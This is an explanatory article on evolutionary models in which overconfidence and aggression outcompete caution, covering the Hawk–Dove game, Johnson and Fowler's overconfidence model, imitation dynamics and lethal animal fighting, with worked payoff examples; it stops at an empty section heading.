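# Evolutionary models in which overconfidence and aggression outcompete caution

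## What overconfidence, aggression and risk-taking are, and why their success is a puzzle

Evolutionary models of overconfidence are mathematical models and computer simulations of contests in which some contestants overrate themselves or fight readily, while others judge accurately and hold back. The contestants compete for something valuable, strategies that earn more become more common, and the modeller looks at which ones remain. Biologists developed the method to explain animal fights, and political scientists and economists later applied it to wars and markets. In several of these models the careful contestants disappear, sometimes even though everyone was better off while they were common. This seems odd, because a contestant that misjudges its own strength ought to make worse decisions than one that judges it accurately.

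### Overconfidence, optimism, aggression and risk-taking

Psychologists measure overconfidence in three ways, which Moore and Healy distinguished in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* after finding that researchers routinely treated them as the same thing. Overestimation is an inflated view of one's own performance, ability or chance of success, as when a student thinks she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz but got three. Overplacement is an inflated view of one's rank, as when she thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is too much certainty in any belief, including an unflattering one. If a hundred students are each 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above it, the group is overprecise, even though those who were wrong had underestimated themselves.

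Moore and Healy found that about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and only 5% overplacement, although a separate literature on the "better-than-average effect" partly overlaps with this research. The imbalance matters for contest models because the outcome of a fight depends on strength relative to the rival. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009), which models such contests, defines overconfidence as believing oneself better than one is. This definition covers overplacement when applied to a rival and overestimation when applied to a task, but it does not cover overprecision.

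Optimism bias means expecting better outcomes, or smaller dangers, than the evidence warrants. In *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) distinguish unrealistic optimism, which concerns what will happen, from the better-than-average effect, which concerns what a person is like now. For example, a mountaineer can judge her climbing ability accurately and still underestimate the chance of an avalanche.

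Aggression and risk-taking don't require false beliefs. Aggression is a willingness to fight for a prize, whatever one believes about the chance of winning. Risk-taking is accepting a gamble whose odds one judges correctly. Observers can easily mistake either for overconfidence. For example, young people seem to make riskier choices than older people, but *Overconfidence over the lifespan* raises the possibility that they are just more tolerant of risk.

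Suppose three small states border the same stronger neighbour, and each attacks it over a disputed province. Each has a three in ten chance of winning.

The overconfident state follows a sensible rule, to attack only weaker neighbours, but its generals wrongly believe that their army is the stronger one. The aggressive state attacks whenever a province is in dispute, even if its chance of winning is one in a hundred. The risk-taking state's generals put their chance of winning at exactly three in ten. They value the province at 100 and expect war losses of 20 whether they win or not, so attacking gains them 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 on average, and they attack.

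The three invasions look identical from outside. Accurate intelligence about the neighbour's army would stop only the overconfident state. If the cost of war rose from 20 to 40, the attack would be worth −10 on average, and only the risk-taking state would call it off. The aggressive state attacks in every case. Optimism bias is different from all three, since a state with this bias could know its odds precisely but expect a war that costs 40 to cost only 20.

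### Fitness, mutants and stable strategies

The models borrow terms from biology, but none of them requires genes. A strategy is a rule of conduct, such as "attack if you think you are stronger". Fitness is the payoff that determines how fast a strategy spreads. *Reciprocity-based cooperative phalanx maintained by overconfident players* (2018) opens with the basic idea of evolutionary game theory, which is that a higher payoff translates into reproductive success, so successful strategies multiply and unsuccessful ones go extinct. A mutant is a rare strategy in a population where almost everyone plays another. For example, a new pricing policy is a mutant if one firm adopts it while the rest of the industry keeps to the old one.

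An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, no rare alternative can displace. To state this exactly, write E(S,T) for the payoff to a contestant who plays S against an opponent who plays T. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every mutant T,

- E(S,S) > E(T,S), or
- E(S,S) = E(T,S) and E(S,T) > E(T,T).

While mutants are rare, almost every opponent plays S, so which strategy does better usually depends on whether E(S,S) or E(T,S) is larger. If they are equal, it depends on the few encounters with mutants.

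A strategy can be evolutionarily stable, meaning that it is hard to dislodge, without being good for those who play it. Trees competing for light are an example. Suppose two short trees standing side by side share sunlight worth 10, so each gets 5. Growing a trunk tall enough to overshadow a neighbour reduces a tree's payoff by 3. A tall tree next to a short one takes all the light and nets 7, while the short one gets nothing. Two tall trees share the light and net 2 each. In a wood of short trees, a tall mutant gets 7 where the others get 5, so tallness spreads. In a wood of tall trees, a short mutant gets 0 where the others get 2, so it dies out. Tallness is therefore evolutionarily stable, even though every tree ends up with 2 instead of 5.

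### How a strategy spreads

Among animals, successful behaviour usually spreads by inheritance, since offspring take after their parents, and parents who win more food or territory raise more offspring. Imitation, in which contestants who do badly copy those who do well, is quicker. Other general staffs can adopt a daring military doctrine within a few years of a quick victory, and a company that bet early on a new product soon has rivals making the same bet. Elimination changes a population without anyone changing their behaviour. When firms go bankrupt or states are conquered, the survivors' behaviour makes up a larger share of what remains.

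Johnson and Fowler's model works with any of these routes. They assume that the fittest are more likely to survive or reproduce, or that the less fit are more likely to copy better strategies. Their results might apply to banks, firms, armies and states, among other contestants. They also expect overconfidence to spread faster among humans than among other organisms, because people can pick it up by learning and imitation, without genetic change.

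In practice, however, the routes require different conditions. Imitation depends on players seeing who is ahead, and a player who overrates its own payoff has little reason to copy anyone. *Reciprocity-based cooperative phalanx maintained by overconfident players* examines this misperception. Elimination doesn't require players to know who is ahead, but it does require failures bad enough to remove a contestant. It also requires a fair number of contestants, because among five firms a single lucky gamble can decide which strategy survives.

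Every route also requires that the trait persist, because selection can't pass on overconfidence that comes and goes from day to day. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, found mixed evidence that it persists. They had 381 baseball fans predict games, solve visual puzzles and guess people's weights. Only overprecision carried over well between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.12 for overestimation and 0.10 for overplacement. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual Differences in Overconfidence*, acknowledge that correlations between single measures tend to be modest, but with the statistical methods that psychologists use for personality traits, they find a stable "core overconfidence" that all three forms share. Both papers study individuals, so they don't show whether a ministry or a company keeps its level of confidence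 as its staff change.

### How common overconfidence is

Most people place themselves above the middle when they compare themselves with others. Van Veelen and Nowak (2011), in *Evolution*, report that in a survey of a million high-school students, 70% rated themselves above-average leaders and 2% below average. They also cite the finding that 94% of college professors think themselves above-average teachers, which comes from a single survey at the University of Nebraska. Zell and colleagues pooled 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants and found that people rated themselves about 0.78 standard deviations above the average peer, a sizeable effect. The effect was smaller for abilities, which are what contests test, than for personality traits.

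None of this proves that anybody is wrong. Kim, Kwon and Chiu (2017), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect Is Observed Because “Average” Is Often Construed as Below-Median*, offer the explanation that many people take "average" to mean somebody worse than the median. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2008), in *A Proper Test of Overconfidence*, show that a majority can rationally rank itself above the middle. They imagine equal numbers of bad, middling and good drivers, whose chances of an accident in a given period are 4/5, 2/5 and 0. Nobody knows their own type at the start. After one period, 3/5 of all drivers have had no accident, and by Bayes' rule each of these should put the chance of being a good driver at 5/9, of being middling at 1/3 and of being bad at 1/9. So 60% of drivers have sound reasons to think themselves better than average.

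A proper test has to measure how sure people are. Benoît and colleagues use the rule that if a fraction y of a group believe, with probability at least q, that they belong in the top x, their beliefs can all be rational only if q × y is no greater than x. Volunteers took an easy test of logic and maths and chose between bets for $10. One choice was between winning for a score in the top 30% and winning on a 50% chance draw. If more than 60% of people prefer the bet on their own score, some of them must be wrong, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The 129 subjects with complete answers looked overconfident by the usual standard, but their bets gave no evidence that they really were. The dispute is still open. Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, cites later studies that did find overconfident patterns under such stricter criteria, including one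 that Benoît and co-authors published in 2014.

Task difficulty matters at least as much as the method. Moore and Healy paid 82 students to take 18 ten-question quizzes. After each quiz, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant.

| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
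| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes the students overestimated their scores but ranked themselves too low against others. On easy quizzes both errors reversed. Moore and Healy argue that people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so they rely partly on what they expected beforehand. These students had expected about 5.4. After a hard quiz, a student lowers her estimate of her own score sharply and her estimate of other people's scores by less, so she concludes that they beat her. Only overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. Ranges in which the students had 90.5% confidence contained the true score 73.1% of the time. Other research has found even lower figures, and Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, put the figure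 at as little as 50% for ranges that should be right 90% of the time.

Experiments with real money have not settled whether people overrate themselves either. In a 2005 experiment by Hoelzl and Rustichini, participants voted on whether a test of knowledge or a die roll would decide who got a bonus. When the test was difficult and the money was real, the majority preferred the die, which the experimenters interpreted as underplacement. Protte repeated the experiment online, and nearly three-quarters of his participants chose the test. Some said they wanted control over the outcome, which people can want without overestimating their own rank. Under the rule of Benoît and colleagues, almost everyone could also rationally prefer betting on being in the top half to taking an even chance.

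Johnson and Fowler start from the premise that most people are overconfident, but the experiments support only the narrower claim that people are too sure of what they know and often overrate themselves on tasks they find easy. A contest over something new and difficult looks more like the hard quiz, and if the pattern carries over, contestants would tend to overrate their rivals.

### The puzzle

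Even a minority of overconfident contestants needs explaining. Johnson and Fowler's null hypothesis was that biases die out because they lead to faulty assessments and bad decisions. They note that a large class of economic models depends on this idea, with learning or evolution rewarding correct beliefs until the incorrect ones are gone. The argument is strong because an accurate contestant can be just as bold as an overconfident one when boldness helps, and can also tell when to stop. Aggression similarly looks wasteful because it leads to fights that the aggressor could have known it would lose. Risk-taking is puzzling only when the gambles lose on average.

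Two explanations for overconfidence recur in the literature: it leads contestants to claim prizes that stronger but hesitant rivals leave alone, and it makes people more persuasive. A further possibility is that a behaviour can succeed by putting an individual ahead of a rival, even if it leaves that individual worse off. If a raider loses 10 and its neighbour loses 30, the raider is poorer but ahead. The raid was worthwhile if the two then compete for something that only the richer can have.

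Van Veelen and Nowak illustrate the point with roulette. To put numbers on their example, suppose 37 gamblers each bet 1 on a different number of a 37-number wheel. Thirty-six lose their stake and one gains 35, so together they lose 1, while people who didn't bet lose nothing. The average gambler does worse than the average abstainer, but the richest person is a gambler. Gambling therefore fades if newcomers copy whichever group earned more on average, but takes over if they copy the richest person. This is why van Veelen and Nowak expect strong, winner-takes-all selection to favour overconfidence.

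## When aggression pays: the Hawk–Dove game

Aggression is the easiest of these traits to model because it doesn't involve beliefs. Biologists began by asking why animals show so much restraint when they fight. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and the Arabian oryx has to kneel to point its horns at a rival. The usual explanation was that all-out fighting would endanger the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) doubted that this was the whole explanation and looked for ways in which restraint benefits the individual animal.

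In "The Logic of Animal Conflict" (1973), John Maynard Smith and George Price simulated contests between five strategies, scoring 60 points for a win and −100 for a serious injury. "Hawk" always fought dangerously until it was hurt or its opponent fled. "Mouse" fled from the first dangerous move. Hawks averaged 80 points against Mice, while Mice averaged only 29 against each other, so a mutant Hawk would thrive in a population of Mice. But Hawks averaged −19.5 against each other, while Mice averaged 19.5 against Hawks because they escaped unhurt and saved time and energy. A mutant Mouse would therefore thrive in a population of Hawks.

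### The payoffs

The Hawk–Dove game reduces this to two strategies. Biologists often credit it to the 1973 paper, though this is not strictly correct (Leimar and McNamara 2023, *Game theory in biology*). The version below comes from Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, with only the letters changed.

Two equally strong contestants want a prize worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, while a Dove makes a show of strength but retreats if attacked. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning V or losing C through injury, so each averages (V − C)/2. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole prize. Two Doves don't fight, and each averages V/2.

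| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Payoff to a Dove | 0 | V/2 |

Everyone in the Hawk–Dove game is equally strong, so no Hawk overrates itself. Johnson and Fowler's model of overconfidence, which has Hawk–Dove as a special case, adds differences in strength.

### How many Hawks there will be

Let x be the share of Hawks in the population. Against a Dove, a Hawk earns V/2 more than a Dove would. Against a Hawk, it earns (V − C)/2 more, which is negative if injuries cost more than the prize. The average advantage of being a Hawk is therefore

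(1 − x) × V/2 + x × (V − C)/2 = (V − xC)/2.

In the standard equation, which *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) applies to behaviour that people learn from each other, the share of Hawks, x, grows at a rate of x(1 − x) times this advantage. Hawks spread while x is below V/C and decline while it is above, so if C is greater than V, their share settles at V/C.

If winning the prize adds 4 to a player's payoff and an injury subtracts 10, everyone in a population of Doves averages 2, and the first Hawk gets 4. Hawks multiply until they are 40% of the population. At that point a Hawk averages 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−3) = 1.2 and a Dove averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so neither has an advantage, and both do worse than the 2 that Doves averaged before there were Hawks.

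If the prize is worth 12 and an injury still subtracts 10, Hawks take over. A Hawk gets 12 against a Dove and averages 1 against another Hawk, while a Dove gets 6 and 0 against the same opponents. Once Hawks have taken over, everyone averages 1, compared with 6 in a population of Doves. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by fighting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither fought.

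More dangerous fights can leave everyone better off. With a prize of 4, raising the harm from an injury from 10 to 20 cuts the share of Hawks to 20% and raises the average payoff from 1.2 to 1.6. But with a prize of 12, raising the harm from 10 to 11 deters nobody and halves the average payoff to 0.5, because greater danger reduces fighting only once the harm from an injury exceeds the value of the prize.

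A 40% share of Hawks could mean that 40% of contestants always fight, or that every contestant fights 40% of the time. The second is an evolutionarily stable strategy. Against a population using it, a mutant averages 1.2 however often it fights, so stability depends on whether the 40% strategy does better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. A mutant that always fights averages −3 against its own kind, while the 40% strategy averages −1.2 against that mutant. Against a mutant that fights with probability p, the 40% strategy outscores the mutant by (C/2)(V/C − p)², which is positive whenever p differs from V/C.

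The first arrangement can also last. Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, studied finite populations, in which luck affects who leaves copies. They set the value of the prize at half the loss from an injury and mixed permanent Hawks, permanent Doves and contestants who choose at random. If the three groups start out equal, their formula gives roughly even odds that the random choosers will take over or die out, leaving the permanent Hawks and Doves. Making a large population larger doesn't change these odds. But random choosers can later invade a population of permanent types, while permanent types hardly ever invade a population of random choosers, so Nunn and colleagues expect random choosers to predominate if new mutants keep appearing.

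The number of contestants also matters. In *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games*, Chen, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2017) model contests in which N contestants compete for one prize and every Hawk except the winner is injured. Doves survive in the population if the harm from an injury exceeds V/(N − 1), where V is the value of the prize. If the prize is worth 12 and an injury does 10 units of harm, Hawks take over when contestants meet in pairs, but not when they meet in threes, because the threshold falls from 12 to 6. A fight among three Hawks injures two of them, and their combined loss of 20 exceeds the value of the prize.

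Contestants in the basic game can't tell Hawks from Doves in advance. If they could, Hawks would do better, because the best reply to a Hawk is to retreat at once. Maynard Smith and Price reasoned that animals would then gain by faking uncontrollable rage, and that their rivals would gain by challenging the fakers. They suggested that elephants may have a signal that can't be faked. A bull in musth, a periodic state of frenzy, secretes a dark fluid from glands on his head, and other elephants avoid him.

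### Fighting to the death

For an animal, the cost of an injury is the offspring it would otherwise have had. Grafen defines the cost of losing a fight, C, as the future reproduction an animal can expect if it retreats minus what it can expect if it fights and loses. In a fight to the death, C is therefore all the future reproduction the loser could have expected had it retreated, which may be very little.

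Suppose an animal is competing for a mate worth 4 offspring, and can expect 10 others if it walks away. A fight to the death against an equal gives it an even chance of 14 offspring or none, an average of 7, so it should retreat. If it could expect only 2 others, fighting would average 3, so it should fight. In general, an animal should fight an equal to the death when the prize is worth more offspring than it could expect by retreating. This is the condition V > C in the Hawk–Dove game.

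In real fights, the weaker side can usually discover that it is losing. Enquist and Leimar (1990), in *The evolution of fatal fighting*, therefore modelled contestants that learn about their relative strength as they fight and can give up at any point before one of them dies. The value of the prize relative to the value of the future was still important to the outcome. In the extreme case, a contestant has no future without the prize, so it has no reason to withdraw even if it knows it is weaker.

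Maynard Smith and Price had seen the same effect in their simulation. When they gave retreating unhurt the same penalty as a serious injury, Hawk became the best strategy. They compared this to a species in which each animal fights only one battle in its life and its reproduction depends entirely on the result. Raising the penalty for injury from 100 to 500, to represent a long-lived animal with many chances to mate, favoured caution even more strongly.

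The animals that kill each other mostly fit this explanation. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, even though they are probably relatives, because at most one can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps compete for the females that emerge in the same fig, and they sever rivals' limbs and decapitate them. Leimar and McNamara cite a comparison across fig wasp species in which males had worse injuries where fewer females emerged. This comparison is better evidence than a list of violent species because it links the amount of violence to the scarcity of the prize. Male bowl and doily spiders fight over females' webs, which are hard to find. Leimar and McNamara report that researchers fitted a version of the model to these fights, including whether they ended in fatal injury or surrender.

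A short life has a similar effect to a rare prize. Males of the parasitic wasp *Anastatus disparis* also kill each other. *Male-male lethal combat in the quasi-gregarious parasitoid Anastatus disparis* gives their lifespan in the field as 5 to 8 days, so each mating can be a large part of a male's lifetime reproduction. Being unable to leave also matters. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* describes worms that develop inside a dead insect, where males coil around each other and often injure or kill their rivals.

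The value of the prize, V, can also depend on how everyone else behaves. Grafen points out that a territory is worth more in a population that respects ownership than in one where territories change hands constantly, because the winner will probably keep it longer. A rise in the number of Hawks could therefore lower V and slow their spread. The simple game leaves out this effect because it treats V as fixed.

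### When contestants copy whoever beat them

So far, strategies have spread according to their average payoff. This is reasonable for animals that inherit their behaviour, and it also fits ordinary imitation. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) describes a version in which a player meets a random member of the population and decides whether to copy them. Players are more likely to switch to the higher-earning strategy than away from it.

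In *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Campigotto (2021) model players who compare themselves with the opponent they have just faced and may switch to that opponent's strategy if the opponent did better. Under this rule, Hawks take over the whole population, however harmful fights are.

This is because only a meeting between a Hawk and a Dove can change anyone's strategy. When two Doves or two Hawks meet, both already play the same strategy, so copying the opponent changes nothing, even for a Hawk injured in the fight. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets nothing, so the Dove may become a Hawk but the Hawk never becomes a Dove. Contestants lose C only when two Hawks fight, so C never affects whether anyone switches.

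If the chance of copying is proportional to the difference in payoffs, the share of Hawks, x, grows at a rate proportional to x(1 − x)V, which stays positive until no Doves are left. Under ordinary imitation, the rate is x(1 − x)(V − xC)/2, which falls to zero when x reaches V/C.

With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, the share of Hawks therefore passes 40% and keeps rising. When 90% are Hawks, a Hawk averages −2.3 and a Dove averages 0.2. But nine out of ten of a Dove's opponents are Hawks, and each of them gets 4 while the Dove gets nothing. Eventually everyone is a Hawk and averages −3, so they would all have been better off without the prize. A single Dove would then get 0, more than the average Hawk, but no one would copy it because its opponent would have got 4.

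Under this rule, hurting a rival helps a strategy spread as much as earning more does. Bilancini and colleagues show that a strategy can take over even if it earns less than an alternative against every opponent, provided that it always leaves its user ahead of anyone who plays differently. Having Doves meet mainly other Doves slows the Hawks' takeover but doesn't prevent it. Adding Bourgeois, a strategy that fights only for what it already owns, doesn't prevent it either. Hawks still take over when players use some other rule up to half the time, as long as they otherwise always copy an opponent who did better.

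Players can also overlook the harm from fighting when they copy someone other than their opponent. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (Loginov, 2019) studies players who look at a random member of the population and copy anyone whose payoff was higher, regardless of how much higher. In the population with 40% Hawks, both strategies average 1.2. A random Hawk has just won 4 with probability 0.8 or lost 10 with probability 0.2, while a Dove has 2 if it shared the prize with another Dove and 0 otherwise. A Dove that looks at a Hawk is therefore four times as likely to see a higher payoff than its own as a lower one, so Hawks keep spreading. Their rare injuries are large enough to cancel their frequent wins, but players who follow this rule ignore the size of the losses. The rule is less extreme than copying one's opponent in one respect, because a strategy that earns less than another against every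 opponent does die out.

*Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) shows that players who copy opponents like this often do not lose out to cleverer ones. In the game of chicken, one of its examples, two drivers head towards each other. They get 3 each if both swerve and 0 each if neither does. If only one swerves, the one who goes straight gets 4 and the other gets 1. The imitator begins by swerving and copies its opponent only if the opponent did strictly better. If the opponent goes straight once, the imitator copies it and never swerves again, because no opponent can then do better in any later round. However many rounds they play, even a perfect strategist who knows the imitator's rule can finish only 3 points ahead. But two drivers who both kept swerving would each have earned 3 in every round.

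The idea came from an experiment in which people played against computer programs in a simulated market with two firms. On average, people easily beat every program except the one that copied whichever player had done better in the previous round. This is evidence that the rule can compete with human opponents, but not that people use it themselves.

The most plausible real cases are those where contestants see little beyond their own opponents. Bilancini and colleagues suggest that this happens when the same physical, social or cultural limits determine both whom people deal with and whom they can observe. Neighbouring villages that raid each other might be an example, as might markets with very few firms. *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* (2020) gives the example of firms that copy the product of whichever rival had the largest market share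 last season. In a market of two, that rival is also the opponent, so a firm that loses customers to a price cut may copy it without considering what a price war would cost. Two states in an arms race are in a similar position if each judges its policy by whether the other is ahead.

The resemblance is weaker if contestants can see how others do elsewhere. A firm that knows that price wars ruined both sides in another industry has a reason not to copy its aggressive rival. The rule also makes little sense when the two sides have different options, as a large army and a guerrilla band do. And it assumes that losers keep playing. If badly beaten Hawks went bankrupt or died, fights between Hawks would reduce their numbers, and the damage from fighting would matter again.

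## How overconfidence beats accurate self-assessment in a contest

In Johnson and Fowler's model, unlike the Hawk–Dove game, contestants differ in strength. Each tries to judge whether it is stronger than its rival, and some overrate themselves. If the prize is valuable enough relative to the harm from fighting, the overconfident contestants displace the accurate ones. This happens because a contestant that judges itself accurately but is unsure of its rival's strength often gives way to a weaker opponent.

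### The rules of the contest

Two contestants each decide whether to claim a prize worth r. There are three possible outcomes:

- If only one of them claims the prize, that contestant gets r and the other gets nothing.
- If both claim it, they fight, and each pays a cost c. The stronger one always wins, so the winner ends up with r − c and the loser with −c.
- If neither claims it, both get nothing.

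Contestants claim the prize if they think they are stronger than their rival. Write θ₁ for a contestant's true capability and θ₂ for its rival's. The contestant believes that its own capability is θ₁ + k, where k is positive if it is overconfident, negative if it is underconfident and zero if it is unbiased. It also misjudges its rival, whose capability it perceives as θ₂ + e. In the simplest version of the model, the error e is either +ε or −ε, with equal probability. The contestant therefore claims the prize if

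θ₁ + k > θ₂ + e.

The bias k is a lasting trait that others can inherit or copy, whereas each contestant draws a new random error e in every contest.

Suppose two kingdoms with strengths of 10.5 and 10 are each deciding whether to claim an island between them, and each misjudges the other's strength by ε = 1 in either direction. The stronger kingdom perceives its neighbour's strength as either 11 or 9. If it judges its own strength accurately, it claims the island when it perceives 9 and holds back when it perceives 11. The weaker kingdom perceives its neighbour's strength as either 11.5 or 9.5, so it also claims the island half the time. The two kingdoms therefore have a one in four chance of fighting, and the weaker kingdom has the same chance of getting the island unopposed. If the stronger kingdom had a bias of k = 1, it would think its strength was 11.5 and always claim the island.

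A contestant's fitness is its average payoff:

p_W(r − c) + p_L(−c) + p_O r.

Here p_W is the probability that it fights and wins, p_L that it fights and loses, and p_O that it claims the prize unopposed.

The rule for claiming leaves out r and c, so contestants consider only whether they would win a fight, not whether the prize is worth one. Selection compensates by changing the bias, k. If claiming is beneficial enough on average, contestants who claim too readily leave more copies of themselves, and their bias spreads. Van Veelen and Nowak describe the bias as a short cut that lets a simple rule produce the right decision, though a contestant with accurate beliefs and a bolder rule could reach it too.

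### An overconfident mutant among accurate contestants

Suppose the prize is worth 2, a fight costs each side 1, and ε is 1. Suppose also that the difference in capability between two contestants follows a standard normal distribution, so its size is less than 1 in about 68% of contests. The table compares unbiased contestants (k = 0) with overconfident ones (k = 1).

| Contestant | Everyone else | Fights and wins | Fights and loses | Claims unopposed | Average payoff |
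|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Unbiased | 8.5% | 8.5% | 32.9% | 0.659 |
| Overconfident | Unbiased | 17.1% | 15.3% | 41.5% | 0.847 |
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 23.9% | 23.9% | 26.1% | 0.523 |
| Unbiased | Overconfident | 15.3% | 17.1% | 17.6% | 0.335 |

In an unbiased population, an overconfident mutant averages 0.847 while everyone else averages 0.659, so overconfidence spreads.

The mutant does better than an unbiased contestant when it is stronger than its rival by less than 1, which happens in 34% of contests. It always claims the prize and averages 1.5, whereas an unbiased contestant would claim it only half the time and average 0.75. The mutant does worse when it is weaker by between 1 and 2, which happens in 14% of contests. An unbiased contestant would always retreat and get 0, but the mutant claims the prize half the time. Whenever it does, its rival resists and wins,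 so the mutant averages −0.5. The two behave identically in all other contests. Averaged over all contests, the mutant gains 0.256 from the first group and loses 0.068 from the second.

The mutant's extra prizes in this example all come from weaker rivals. The usual explanation is slightly different. Van Veelen and Nowak describe a weak contestant who wins a prize because a stronger rival overestimates her and backs off. That happens here too, but just as often for unbiased contestants, since either type claims the prize half the time against a slightly stronger rival. If the mutant's bias were larger than ε, or if errors followed a normal distribution, it would also win more prizes from stronger rivals who hesitate.

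The payoff from overconfidence falls as it spreads. When everyone is overconfident, the average payoff is 0.523, compared with 0.659 in an unbiased population. The share of contests in which nobody claims the prize falls from 17% to zero, but the share that end in a fight rises from 17% to 48%. The extra fights lower the average payoff by more than the additional claimed prizes raise it.

The result is another prisoner's dilemma, and unbiased self-assessment still can't spread. An unbiased mutant in the overconfident population averages only 0.335. It avoids some hopeless fights, but it still gives way to slightly weaker rivals half the time, and it meets resistance more often when it claims a prize than it would have before overconfidence spread.

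### Why the bias doesn't keep growing

At first, more overconfidence is better. In the unbiased population, a mutant with a bias of 2 would average 0.921, compared with 0.847 for a mutant with a bias of 1. The more biased mutant's rivals hesitate so often that it can profitably challenge even somewhat stronger ones.

But in a population where everyone has a bias of 1, a mutant with a bias of 2 averages only 0.341, compared with 0.523 for everyone else. A bias of ε is just enough to cancel the worst error a contestant can make about its rival, so a contestant with this bias claims every prize for which it is the stronger. Any more bias only leads it to challenge stronger rivals, which never back down because they are overconfident too. Extreme overconfidence can therefore spread while accurate contestants are common, but moderate overconfidence does better once overconfidence is common.

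By the same reasoning, overconfidence can beat pure aggression. A contestant who claims every prize, however strong its rival is, averages 0.261 in the population with a bias of 1. If everyone behaved this way, they would all average 0, and a mutant with a bias of 1 would average 0.261 because it sometimes notices that a rival is too strong and retreats.

### How valuable the prize has to be

Johnson and Fowler found that the outcome depends on the prize-to-cost ratio, r/c. When the error about the rival takes only two values:

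- If r/c is above 3/2, only overconfidence (k = ε) is stable.
- If r/c is between 1/3 and 3/2, the population can settle into a mixture of overconfident and underconfident contestants, or it can remain unbiased if errors are small.
- If r/c is below 1/3, only underconfidence (k = −ε) is stable.

The value 3/2 comes from asking whether an underconfident mutant would do better in a population where everyone is overconfident. The two types behave differently only when the difference in strength is less than 2ε.

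When the contestant is slightly stronger than its rival, it claims the prize every time if it is overconfident and only half the time if it is underconfident. The rival resists half the time, so each extra claim gains r − c/2 on average. When the contestant is slightly weaker, it claims the prize half the time if it is overconfident and never if it is underconfident. The rival always resists and wins, so each extra claim loses c. The two cases are equally common, so overconfidence does better if r − c/2 > c, or equivalently r/c > 3/2.

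The threshold of 1/3 comes from the same comparison in an underconfident population. Slightly weaker rivals never resist, so an extra claim against them is worth r. Slightly stronger rivals resist half the time, so an extra claim against them is worth (r − c)/2. The sum of these is positive if r/c is greater than 1/3. Neither threshold depends on how large the errors are.

Between the two thresholds, overconfident contestants do well when most others are underconfident, and underconfident contestants do well when most others are overconfident. The population can therefore settle at a mixture in which the overconfident share is

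(3r − c)/(r + 2c).

The table below shows the average payoffs when the prize is worth 1. As before, a fight lowers each side's payoff by 1, and ε is 1.

| Contestant | Among unbiased | Among overconfident | Among underconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.244 | 0.005 | 0.329 |
| Overconfident | 0.261 | 0.023 | 0.500 |
| Underconfident | 0.176 | 0.142 | 0.261 |

An overconfident mutant can still invade the unbiased population, because it averages 0.261 while the unbiased contestants average 0.244. Overconfident contestants then keep outperforming unbiased ones until no unbiased ones are left. By then, fights are so common that everyone averages only 0.023. An underconfident mutant averages 0.142 in this population, so underconfidence spreads. The population settles when two-thirds are overconfident and one-third underconfident, with both groups averaging 0.182. An unbiased mutant would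 average 0.113, so it couldn't invade.

Among overconfident rivals, an unbiased contestant does worse than either an underconfident or an overconfident one. An underconfident contestant never challenges a stronger rival, so it never loses a fight, and an overconfident contestant never gives way to a weaker rival. An unbiased contestant makes both mistakes. It does worst even when the prize is worth 2, with an average of 0.335 compared with 0.403 for an underconfident mutant.

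In this middle range, whether overconfident mutants can invade an unbiased population depends on how large the errors are relative to differences in strength. With k = ε, overconfidence helps when a contestant is stronger by less than ε and hurts when it is weaker by between ε and 2ε. If ε is only 0.1, these situations are almost equally common, and an unbiased population can resist both kinds of biased mutant for values of r/c from about 0.34 to 1.49. If ε is 1, near-equal contests are much more common than lopsided ones, and the range shrinks to about 0.56 to 0.90. Above about ε = 1.35, an unbiased population cannot resist both kinds at any value of r/c.

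The size of the mutation also matters. When the prize is worth 1 and ε is 1, a mutant with a bias of 1 does better than the unbiased majority, but one with a bias of less than about 0.7 does worse. If confidence changes only in small steps, a population could therefore remain unbiased, even though a sudden jump in confidence would be advantageous. When the prize is worth 2, even a slight bias is advantageous.

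The two-valued error simplifies the mathematics, but real misjudgements vary in size. Johnson and Fowler also considered normally distributed errors, which make small mistakes common and large ones rare. In this version, the population switches from underconfidence to overconfidence when r/c is near 0.7.

A rough calculation shows why the figure is below 1. Imagine two evenly matched rivals who each claim the prize half the time. A contestant who claims it has an even chance of getting r unopposed, and otherwise enters a fight that is worth r/2 − c on average. The claim is therefore worth

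r/2 + (r/2 − c)/2 = 3r/4 − c/2,

which is positive when r/c is above 2/3.

A ratio of 0.7 is quite low. Each side loses c in a fight, so their combined losses are almost three times the value of the prize. Contestants would not choose to fight if they could agree on another way to settle the dispute. Overconfidence can still spread because many claims go unopposed, and an unopposed claimant gets the prize without losing anything.

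### Why worse information produces more bias

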